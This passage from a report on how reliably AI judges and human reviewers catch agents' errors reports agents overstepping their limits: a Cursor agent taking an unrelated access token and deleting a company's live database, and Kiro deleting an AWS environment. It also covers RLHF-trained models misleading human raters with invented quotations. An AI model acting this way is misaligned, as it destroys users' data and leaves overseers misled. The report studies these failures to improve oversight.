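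The evidence that AI judges generally favour agents built on their own family of models is weak. Wang and colleagues measured how much more often a judge accepted failed runs by agents from its own family than by other agents, and compared that gap with the gap for judges from other families. Across the six methods, the Qwen judges were 8.8 points harsher on their own family, and the GPT-5 mini judges showed no clear difference. The simple method with GPT-5 mini did favour its own family by 11 points, but this estimate rests on 56 failed runs and has a margin of error from about 1 to 21 points. In Li's data on web agents, two of 14 comparisons within a family showed favouritism and one showed the opposite.

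### Narrow questions get better answers

The best results for a judge come from *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), where the judge rules on specific checks and never on the overall quality of the work. Agents work through a simulated day in an office job, with other language models playing the colleagues. The 100 tasks have 566 checks in total. Each check names one thing the agent must do or must not do, the facts this requires, and examples of what to accept and reject. The judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, quotes evidence for each ruling, and a program confirms that the quotations exist.

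Human reviewers who didn't know the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 93.1% of checks, and with each other on 90.4%. Because agents pass most checks, chance alone would produce agreement on about three-quarters of them. Two reviewers then discussed 150 whole runs until they agreed on every check. The judge's verdict matched theirs on 94.7% of the runs, and in the other eight runs it accepted work they had rejected. Agreement was lower, at 81.7%, on checks of whether the agent had kept information confidential.

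Barres and colleagues also tried judging without the checks. Five models read 446 runs and answered one question, whether the agent had handled the workday well. Four of the five accepted 62 to 78% of the runs that had failed the checks.

In one task, an agent working as a television programming director offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. The advertiser's contract, which was in the agent's files, showed that the offer needed this approval. This happened in two runs. The five models read each run three times and accepted the work in all 30 readings. In 19 of them, the judge described the offer and approved of it. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, reasoned that "the slot is hers to schedule".

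This example is fairly typical. The team collected failed checks from runs that a judge had accepted, counting only checks that all the human reviewers had rated as fair. In 47% of these cases, the judge's reason didn't mention the failure. In another 39%, the judge described the agent's action and called it correct, and in 14% it noted the problem but accepted the run anyway.

The judges without checks weren't told what standard to apply, so part of the gap is a disagreement about what "well" means. A company that asks a judge only whether its agent did a good job has the same problem. It can get closer to the 93% by writing down specific requirements for each type of request, such as confirming a customer's identity before moving money. That takes work. The CoworkerBench researchers spent at least two weeks revising tasks before accepting any, and outside reviewers then found more to fix.

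### Work that nobody can reduce to checks

Some judgements are hard to break down this way, such as which of two research proposals deserves funding. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers chose the better proposal in each pair and discussed their disagreements, and the benchmark kept only the choices they felt strongly about. Even so, the paper estimates that a human expert would agree with the labels only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40 and 60% about 95% of the time, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance.

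A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the model. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both scores, but there is little reason yet to base decisions on a judge's verdict for work of this kind.

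### Comparing an old agent with a new one

A company that upgrades its agent may assume that even a poor judge can tell whether the new version is better, because the judge would make the same errors on both versions and they would cancel out. Li tested this assumption on 35 coding agents, including 20 pairs of successive versions, using 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The main results cover three of the four judges, because the fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through due to an outage. Li also compared two customer-service agents on 155 tasks from tau-bench.

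Li's judges made far more errors than the best judges of phone tasks, as the table shows. The figures for code are medians across the 35 agents, and J is the difference between the two rates.

| Work and judge | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone tasks, Gemini 3 Flash (Wang and colleagues) | 96% | 15% | 0.81 |
| Code, GPT-6 Sol (Li) | 78% | 40% | 0.38 |
| Code, Gemini 3.5 Flash (Li) | 90% | 66% | 0.25 |
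| Code, GPT-5 mini (Li) | 87% | 66% | 0.21 |
| Customer service, GPT-5 mini (Li) | 81% | 57% | 0.24 |
| Customer service, GPT-6 Sol (Li) | 21% | 7% | 0.14 |

The medians don't show how widely the results varied between agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 7.5% of the failed patches from one agent and 95% of those from another. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than from the less capable half. They also accepted good patches from the more capable agents more often, but the difference was smaller, so J fell as ability rose. Li later found the same trend in eight agents built with OpenHands, a different software framework, although on the same 250 tasks.

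Nobody knows why this happens. Capable agents may fail by a smaller margin, and their failures may look more like successes. If so, judges should accept more failures on tasks that other agents solved. They did on web tasks, but they accepted fewer on coding tasks. Faulty tests could also create the trend if capable agents more often wrote good patches that the tests wrongly rejected. Li found no sign of this when using GPT-5.5 as a separate reviewer, which disputed test failures about equally often for strong and weak agents.

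The judges still ranked the 35 agents in roughly the same order as the tests did. They were less reliable on successive versions of an agent, where the true differences are small. Three judges and 20 pairs of versions gave 60 comparisons. In eight of them, the judge showed a clear improvement that the tests couldn't confirm. For example, two judges credited a new set-up of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points, while its test score fell by 0.4. Some of these improvements may be real but too small for 250 tasks to establish. In three other comparisons, the judge missed an improvement that the tests showed. No judge clearly preferred a version that the tests showed to be clearly worse.

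That did happen in customer service, where GPT-6 Sol reversed the nine-point gap between the two retail agents because it enforced a rule that the state check doesn't cover. The other three judges put the agents in the right order but overstated the gap, at 11 to 21 points. When Li counted a conversation as successful only if at least three of the four judges accepted it, the error in retail fell to half a point because the judges' biases happened to offset one another. On code, a majority vote of the three judges removed neither the version-dependent error nor the mistaken decisions.

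### Correcting the judge's score

If a company knows a judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the share of work the judge accepts to the share that is really good. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The judged rate equals the wrong-acceptance rate plus J times the true rate, so

true rate = (judged rate − wrong-acceptance rate) / J.

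Suppose an airline tests a judge on its current agent's work and finds that the judge accepts 90% of good work and 30% of bad work, so J is 0.6. Overall, the judge accepts 72% of the agent's work. The formula gives (72 − 30) / 0.6, or 70%, which is the true share of good work.

The airline then tests a new version that gets 73% right, a true gain of 3 points. If its error rates stay the same, the judge accepts 73.8% of the new version's work. J reduces the apparent gain to 1.8 points, and the formula corrects it to 3.

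But suppose the new version's failures are more convincing, and the judge accepts 48.5% of them instead of 30%. Failures make up 27% of its work, so this adds 5 points to the new version's score. The airline doesn't know about the change and still uses the old rates in the formula.

| | True rate | Judged rate | "Corrected" with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 72% | 70% |
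| New version | 73% | 78.8% | 81.3% |
| Gain | 3 points | 6.8 points | 11.3 points |

The judge's scores show more than twice the true gain, and the corrected scores show nearly four times the true gain. Dividing by J undoes the shrinkage, but it also increases the 5 points of version-dependent error to 8.3. The lower J is, the more this error grows. The distortion is worst when two versions are close in quality, because the error is then large relative to the true difference.

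In Li's coding data, applying the old version's error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of them, the formula produced a success rate below 0% or above 100%. The three judges had typical J values between 0.19 and 0.38 on these pairs, so the correction multiplied version-dependent errors by roughly three to five. Some of the increase comes from chance errors in measuring the old rates, which the formula also magnifies. But in simulations of judges whose errors didn't depend on the version, the correction multiplied the average error by only about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with about 5 in the real data.

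The correction did more harm than good in every dataset Li examined, but the amount of harm varied with the judge and the type of work. In the part of the data that Claude Opus 5.5 completed, the correction raised the average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. For judges of web agents, the error rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

The formula is sound when the error rates come from the version being scored. But measuring those rates requires correct labels for a sample of that version's work, and a company with those labels can use them more directly.

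### Labelling both versions

Li's remedy is to draw tasks at random, run both versions on each, and obtain a reference result for both from tests, a database check or an expert. Each task then shows a gain, a loss or no difference, and their average estimates the true gain. This estimate doesn't use the judge's verdicts, so the judge's errors can't bias it.

The judge can still make the estimate more precise, because it can score both versions on every task, including those nobody has labelled. Suppose the labelled tasks show a gain of 5 points. On the same tasks the judge reports a gain of 8 points, but on the full set it reports only 6. The sample probably happened to favour the new version, so the estimate should come down a little. The method, called prediction-powered inference, computes

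estimated gain = labelled gain + w × (judged gain on all tasks − judged gain on labelled tasks).

The weight w reflects how closely the judge's verdicts follow the true results. With a weight of 0.3, the estimate would be 5 + 0.3 × (6 − 8), or 4.4 points. Any bias the judge has in favour of the new version affects both terms in the brackets, so it cancels out on average.

The benefit is small. With 80 labelled tasks, using the judge narrowed the 95% interval around the estimated gain from 14.9 points to 14.2, or by about 5%. Labelling another five to ten tasks would narrow it about as much. When Li gave the judge full weight instead of adjusting w to the data, the interval widened to 19.8 points. On web tasks, where the judges were better, they narrowed the interval by 13%.

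Successive versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the tasks where they differ show which one is better. The judges were poor at spotting those differences. The typical correlation between the judged and the true differences was 0.21, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. An interval 14 points wide can't confirm a gain of 3 points, so a company that cares about such a gain needs many more than 80 labelled tasks. Li suggests using the judge to decide which upgrades are worth the cost of labelling.

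Several features of the study limit how far its numbers apply elsewhere. The reference results for code come from the SWE-bench tests, which are themselves faulty, and no human expert has yet checked those results for this study. The customer-service results cover only two agents. Li's code and the individual verdicts aren't public, so nobody else can rerun the analysis. The judges of code could read a patch but not run it. A judge that can run the code might make fewer errors, and its errors might depend less on which agent wrote the patch.

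## How well do people catch an agent's errors?

Many companies have a person check an agent's work, hoping to catch errors that a test or an AI judge missed. In the most direct experiment so far, people told to look for mistakes still accepted nearly half of an agent's wrong answers. That experiment was small, but people also missed many errors in studies of other kinds of review.

### Three studies of a web agent

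*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and shows the user its plan, regular screenshots and a written account of each action.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart and five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers. The third task was to work out how much a family would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it.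 Three of those six participants noticed the problem but still didn't reach the right answer.

In the second study, participants reviewed finished runs and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared three ways of summarising the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A cited summary explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

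| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification looks best, but each design had its own three questions, and only two of those had wrong answers. One unusually hard question could therefore account for the whole gap between 9 and 15.

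For the third study, the team added the specification to the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent built on GPT-5, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

Participants gave 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the ordinary interface (73%) and 37 with the new one (77%). The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and accepted 22 of the 24 right answers with the ordinary interface and all 24 with the new one. J, the measure used earlier for AI judges, rose from 0.46 to 0.54 even though participants caught no more wrong answers.

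Participants took an average of 230 seconds to catch an error with the new interface and 271 with the old. They were also more confident with the new interface when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The ticks may partly explain this higher confidence. The researchers placed them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting got a green tick.

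With only twelve participants, the study shows little more than that such errors are easy to miss. The catch rate of 13 in 24 is consistent with a true rate between a third and three-quarters, and the new interface could have raised or lowered that rate by 25 percentage points without the study detecting it. The time saving could also be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence only just exceeds its margin of error, and it is one of several comparisons in the study. All the participants worked in technology and had used agents before, so the results may not apply to other reviewers.

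### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. For example, one participant in the first Microsoft study read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and accepted this, although the browser showed two. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises the two types of mistake that psychologists attribute to this bias. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person gives up a correct judgement because the system suggests a wrong one.

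The best-known experiment on relying on AI at work, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The researchers also set a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, and designed it so that the model would get it wrong. The summary *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI got this case right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. On average, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

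The journal article appeared in March 2026, but the working paper dates from September 2023 (Harvard D3, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). The 19-point loss was therefore measured with GPT-4, on a case chosen because GPT-4 failed it, and a current model may well solve the same case. The experiment measured the consultants' own final answers rather than their ability to review someone else's, so some of the loss may come from analysis they never did. Still, the tendency doesn't seem to have gone away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and notes that its size varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

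### Wrong answers that convince people

The way developers train a model may make its wrong answers harder to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward a model for responses that people rate highly, usually by using a second model that imitates the ratings. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a wrong but convincing one, the training rewards both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people caught the errors of two small language models before and after training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They paid 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes for each. Correct verdicts earned more money. After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted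 on the reading questions rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models had become barely more accurate. Each reading question had two possible answers, so people guessing at random would have accepted about half of the wrong ones, fewer than these readers accepted after training.

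The trained models invented convincing quotations and wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the few simple tests the students tried. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the original study's code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the training questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the passages. Under those conditions, the model could only learn to sound right. In the one setting they reran, they gave both models the full text and made some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward without becoming more accurate.

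Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, and they still think the general risk is plausible. Their criticism undermines the claim that ordinary training produces this effect, but it weakens the finding about reviewers less. Wen and colleagues compared wrong acceptances only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise shows how much the presentation of a wrong answer can affect the people judging it.

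### Plausible steps and long traces

Reviewers often treat a sensible process as proof of a correct result. In the second Microsoft study, six of the twelve participants cited the agent's process as a reason for accepting a wrong answer. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. But an agent can visit the right website, open the right page and still copy the wrong number. Participants scored lowest on wrong answers with the flowchart, which put the most emphasis on the process. This fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence because the questions differed.

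Reading the whole trace would reveal more of these slips, but traces are long. Nine of the twelve participants in the first study found the agent's text, screenshots or plans too wordy or repetitive, or had trouble picking out the steps. A summary is quicker to read but can leave out the step that went wrong.

Besides length, the location of the evidence can make errors hard to catch. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which presents an AI system for scientific research, includes an experiment in which AI auditors looked for falsified claims in the reports of three research agents. In one report, the researchers had raised a data-coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true figure was in a separate file that the relevant summary only pointed to. In another report, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning about how the agent had tested its models,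 because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Unlike software, people get bored, so a human reviewer with a deadline would probably have even more trouble finding such evidence.

### Standards that move during the review

Reviewers can change their idea of a correct answer after seeing the agent's work. In the first Microsoft study, one participant noticed that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". Others added items to the order after seeing the menu, or asked for a different format once the list was finished. Aquarium ticket prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price.

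Some changes to the standard are reasonable, since people often don't know exactly what they want until they see a draft. But these changes make errors harder to count. A reviewer may relax the standard and accept work that doesn't meet the original request, or tighten it and reject work that does. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their scoring to each participant's changes, but a company that keeps only the final verdict couldn't do the same.

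### Fatigue as the volume grows

Agents can produce work faster than people can check it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents work on scientific problems for a few weeks and estimate that they would need months to fully review the output. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

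*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that people will miss more errors when they are under pressure to review large volumes quickly, and that agents' errors may not resemble the human ones that reviewers know how to spot. Both points are plausible, but the paper supports them with argument rather than measurement. The survey measures time spent and doesn't count missed errors. To measure the effect of fatigue, researchers would have to compare the same reviewers' catch rates at the start and end of a long shift, or with small and large workloads.

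### What developers do in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of them highly experienced and 12 of them at Microsoft. Few watched their agents at work, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning. They concentrated on planning the task beforehand and reviewing the code afterwards, and for the review they described four shortcuts:

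- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, explanations and the names of functions for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

Each shortcut saves time but carries a risk. The faults in SWE-bench's tests show that bad code can pass tests. Skimming catches only errors that are visible on the surface. Even careful reading is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what a mistake would look like. One developer read every line of a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and shipped it.

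Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes.

Not everyone took shortcuts, and the same person might review one project closely and another hardly at all. One developer approved every line of code that other systems depended on. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes, which may be a sensible use of limited time. The interviews record how developers describe their habits and don't measure how many errors got through. The participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, so the same habits may work less well on longer ones.

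### Good work that people reject

People may also be too suspicious. One of the developers reported reviewing agents' code more strictly than a colleague's. This could catch more bad code, but it could also lead reviewers to reject good code merely because a machine wrote it.

To test directly whether an AI label changes reviewers' verdicts, researchers could show them identical work with half of the copies labeled at random as AI-made. Experiments like this on agents' work are hard to find. In the nearest one, as *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes it, researchers gave clinicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and found no difference in the clinicians' accuracy. The AI label apparently didn't make them more wary, but because the advice was wrong, the result doesn't show whether they would have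 marked down a correct report.

Wrong rejections were rare in the second and third Microsoft studies, where participants gave the correct verdict on 79 of 84 right answers. Those questions had definite answers, but reviewers have more room to object when quality is a matter of judgement. METR's maintainers, who didn't know who had written each patch, accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their own projects had already adopted. If a company's staff reject a lot of agents' work, it therefore can't conclude that they are prejudiced against AI without knowing how often they reject comparable work by people.

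### How well people review one another

People miss many errors in human work too. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a trial in which a medical journal sent reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses. The 221 who replied found two on average, and 16% found none. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a similar trial in which a journal invited 607 reviewers to assess papers with nine major planted errors. They found 2.6 on average.

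These catch rates of 25 to 29% are lower than the 54% in the third Microsoft study, but the tasks were different. The journal reviewers had to find several faults in a long paper, whereas Microsoft's participants gave one verdict on one answer. A reviewer who finds two serious faults and misses six may still correctly reject the paper, but the 16% who found nothing had no such reason to reject it.

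AI systems may do better at this kind of search. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system could find most of the errors by objecting to every sentence. The papers and errors also differed from those in the medical trials, so the scores can't be compared directly.

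### Can anything keep people effective?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces more information than its user can follow and keeps asking for approval, so the user starts approving requests without looking closely. The user also does less of the work themselves and gradually loses the skill needed to judge it. If the developer trains the agent on those careless approvals, the agent may learn to produce work that tired people approve.

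The interviews and the Microsoft studies show that people skim, take shortcuts and miss errors, which supports the first part of this argument. The evidence for a gradual decline is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility, and they rely largely on research into earlier kinds of automation, users' accounts of their experience and early studies of chatbots. To measure a decline, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers of agents for months, which neither the interviews nor the Microsoft studies did.

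People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user must keep track of and authorise. This difference will make adapting harder, but it doesn't rule it out.

Better tools can help people catch at least some errors. In *DiscoveryAgent*, eight reviewers had an hour to find errors planted in an AI-written research paper. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved records of the research and an AI assistant that could search them and answer questions. Reviewers with the assistant found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the others.

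The gap is large, but four people per group is too few to show how much the assistant would help in general, and the team was testing its own tool. The planted errors were also the kind that a search of the records should reveal, since they were places where the paper misrepresented the code or the records. The assistant also made mistakes. In one session, it withdrew a claimed error after the reviewer pointed to evidence against it.

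Microsoft's new interface presented the agent's own account more clearly, but people caught no more errors. The audit assistant, by contrast, let users compare the agent's claims with the underlying evidence.

General training has less support. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of 22 randomised trials, found little evidence that training or checklists improve the reviews that journals receive. Adding a reviewer with statistical expertise improved the final papers, though only two trials tested this, both at the same journal. For a company, this suggests choosing reviewers who already know the subject before paying for a course in spotting AI errors.

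Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in agents' work to see whether reviewers notice, and using the misses to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. An airline could add cases to a reviewer's queue in which the agent announced a refund it never issued, and make sure none of them reached a customer. If the reviewer caught 10 of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 73%. Catching 100 of 200 would narrow the range to about 43 to 57%.

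Such a test shows only how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors planted in it. In Litvak's experiment, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where information had been deleted from a paper. An airline that planted only visible mistakes, such as a wrong refund amount, wouldn't learn whether its reviewers notice a missing identity check. It would also need to include refunds known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

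## What has happened when organisations acted on wrong outputs?

Nobody lost anything when an evaluator accepted bad work in the experiments described so far, but companies and governments have lost data, orders and consulting fees by acting on AI systems' mistakes. In the best-documented cases, usually either no safeguard was in place to prevent the damage, or people accepted the work apparently without checking the part that was wrong. Seldom was the cause an evaluator that examined the faulty output and misjudged it.

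In the first two cases here, an agent took the harmful action itself. In the others, a person followed an AI tool's advice or put its text into a report.

### The AWS interruption of December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and uses in its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In mid-December, engineers let Kiro make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. For 13 hours, AWS customers could not use a tool for tracking their cloud spending.

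By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. But Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Cord Cutters News explains in *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* that Kiro inherited those permissions, so the deletion didn't trigger the approval by several people that AWS normally requires for big changes. It is unclear from Amazon's statement whether the engineer approved the deletion.

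The loss was small. Amazon says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. It has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused the incident and whether there was a second one. Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" and calls the incident user error, not an AI failure. The Financial Times linked a second incident to an AI coding assistant, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Financial Times also reports Amazon's explanation that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon's two statements are consistent only if it doesn't count internal disruption as affecting AWS.

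Ordinary software had caused a far more damaging AWS outage two months earlier, in October. It lasted 15 hours and disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Amazon attributed it to a bug in its automation software, as Engadget noted in *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

### PocketOS loses its database for a weekend

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It took an access token from an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database.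 Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

No person approved this action. Railway's API ran any command that came with a valid token, and deletions took effect immediately. Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who made the same deletion on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the account.

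The agent also had a set of written rules. Crane argues that it broke them, and the agent agreed when asked. But the one rule about destructive actions that Crane quotes forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands", and git is a system for storing versions of code. The rule's wording therefore didn't cover deleting a storage volume, though a sensible engineer would have understood its purpose.

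On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane gives no figure for the cost.

Railway restored the data on Sunday. Its chief executive told ABC News that his team had done so 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway now also delays deletions sent through its programming interface by 48 hours.

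Crane and Railway dispute how much protection was available. Crane says that customers couldn't restrict what a token was allowed to do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the option wasn't obvious to someone creating a token. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted along with the volume. Railway kept separate copies for disasters, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and more than 30 hours later Railway still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover anything. Much of the harm to the rental firms came from the slow recovery, since Saturday's customers might never have noticed the deletion if Railway had restored the data on Friday afternoon.

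### Bad judgement and excess permissions

Both incidents required two faults, a drastic choice by the agent and permission to carry it out. If PocketOS's token had covered only web addresses, the agent could have made the same bad choice and received an error message. With better judgement, the agent would have left the token alone, but the token would still have been dangerous.

No check of the agent's outputs would have revealed the excess permissions. From the day PocketOS created the token, it could delete the database. An evaluator grading the agent's work before April 24 might have seen only finished tasks and been right to accept them all. A state check after the deletion would have rightly rejected the run, but the data would already have been gone. A company finds this kind of fault by listing what each account and token can do.

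Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. Any tool or engineer could be given the wrong permissions, but that doesn't explain why Kiro deleted the environment. An engineer with the same access might have tried something less drastic first.

Abdelwahab thinks agents make broad permissions more dangerous. An agent works faster than a person, may not grasp the difference between a test system and a live one, and tends to keep going after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. The PocketOS case fits the second point well. But Abdelwahab offers no data, and Railway has an interest in placing some of the blame on the agent.

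Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This may be right, but a language model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake whether or not it gives the real cause, so the reply is weaker evidence than the logged command.

To prevent a repeat, Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't give by itself, such as a reply to a text message, while Railway chose to delay deletions by 48 hours. A confirmation can stop a deletion altogether, but only if someone reads the request and doesn't approve it out of habit. The delay works even if nobody is paying attention at the time, as long as somebody notices before it ends.

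### Amazon's store outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon acknowledges that AI played a part in one of them. An AI tool drew inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer followed it. The tool acted as an assistant here, not as an agent, because a person carried out the change. (Roytburg quotes a version of the statement that has "an agent" where Amazon's page has "an AI tool".)

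The engineer accepted the advice, and evidently either didn't check it against current documentation or had none to check it against. A second control then failed. Large companies usually limit how far a faulty change can spread before somebody notices it, but here the limits were too weak, and Amazon said its systems allowed the engineering team's error "to have broader impact than it should have".

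The reported losses are large, but most have no established link to AI. On March 2, shoppers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. An internal review named Amazon's AI assistant Q as one of the main contributors, according to Business Insider's *Amazon orders 90-day reset after code mishaps cause millions of lost orders*. An outage on March 5 cost Amazon another 6.3 million orders, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. This appears to be the outage of nearly six hours in which customers couldn't buy anything or see prices. If the March 2 incident is the one that Amazon acknowledges, it accounts for less than 2% of the orders lost on the two days. Some shoppers presumably came back later, so the number of lost sales is lower.

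Amazon has since updated its internal guidance but still disputes how the press described the outages. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for a meeting of engineers that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg writes that, according to the newspaper, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

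Both accounts could be mostly true. A change that an engineer makes by hand after asking an AI tool for advice could count as an "AI-assisted change" without involving "AI-written code". The note also covered several months, while Amazon's reply covers the outages of about a week. Amazon's claim that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. If the engineer acted on wrong advice from an AI tool, the advice was surely part of the cause, even if better safeguards would have contained the damage.

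According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, wrote in the same note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

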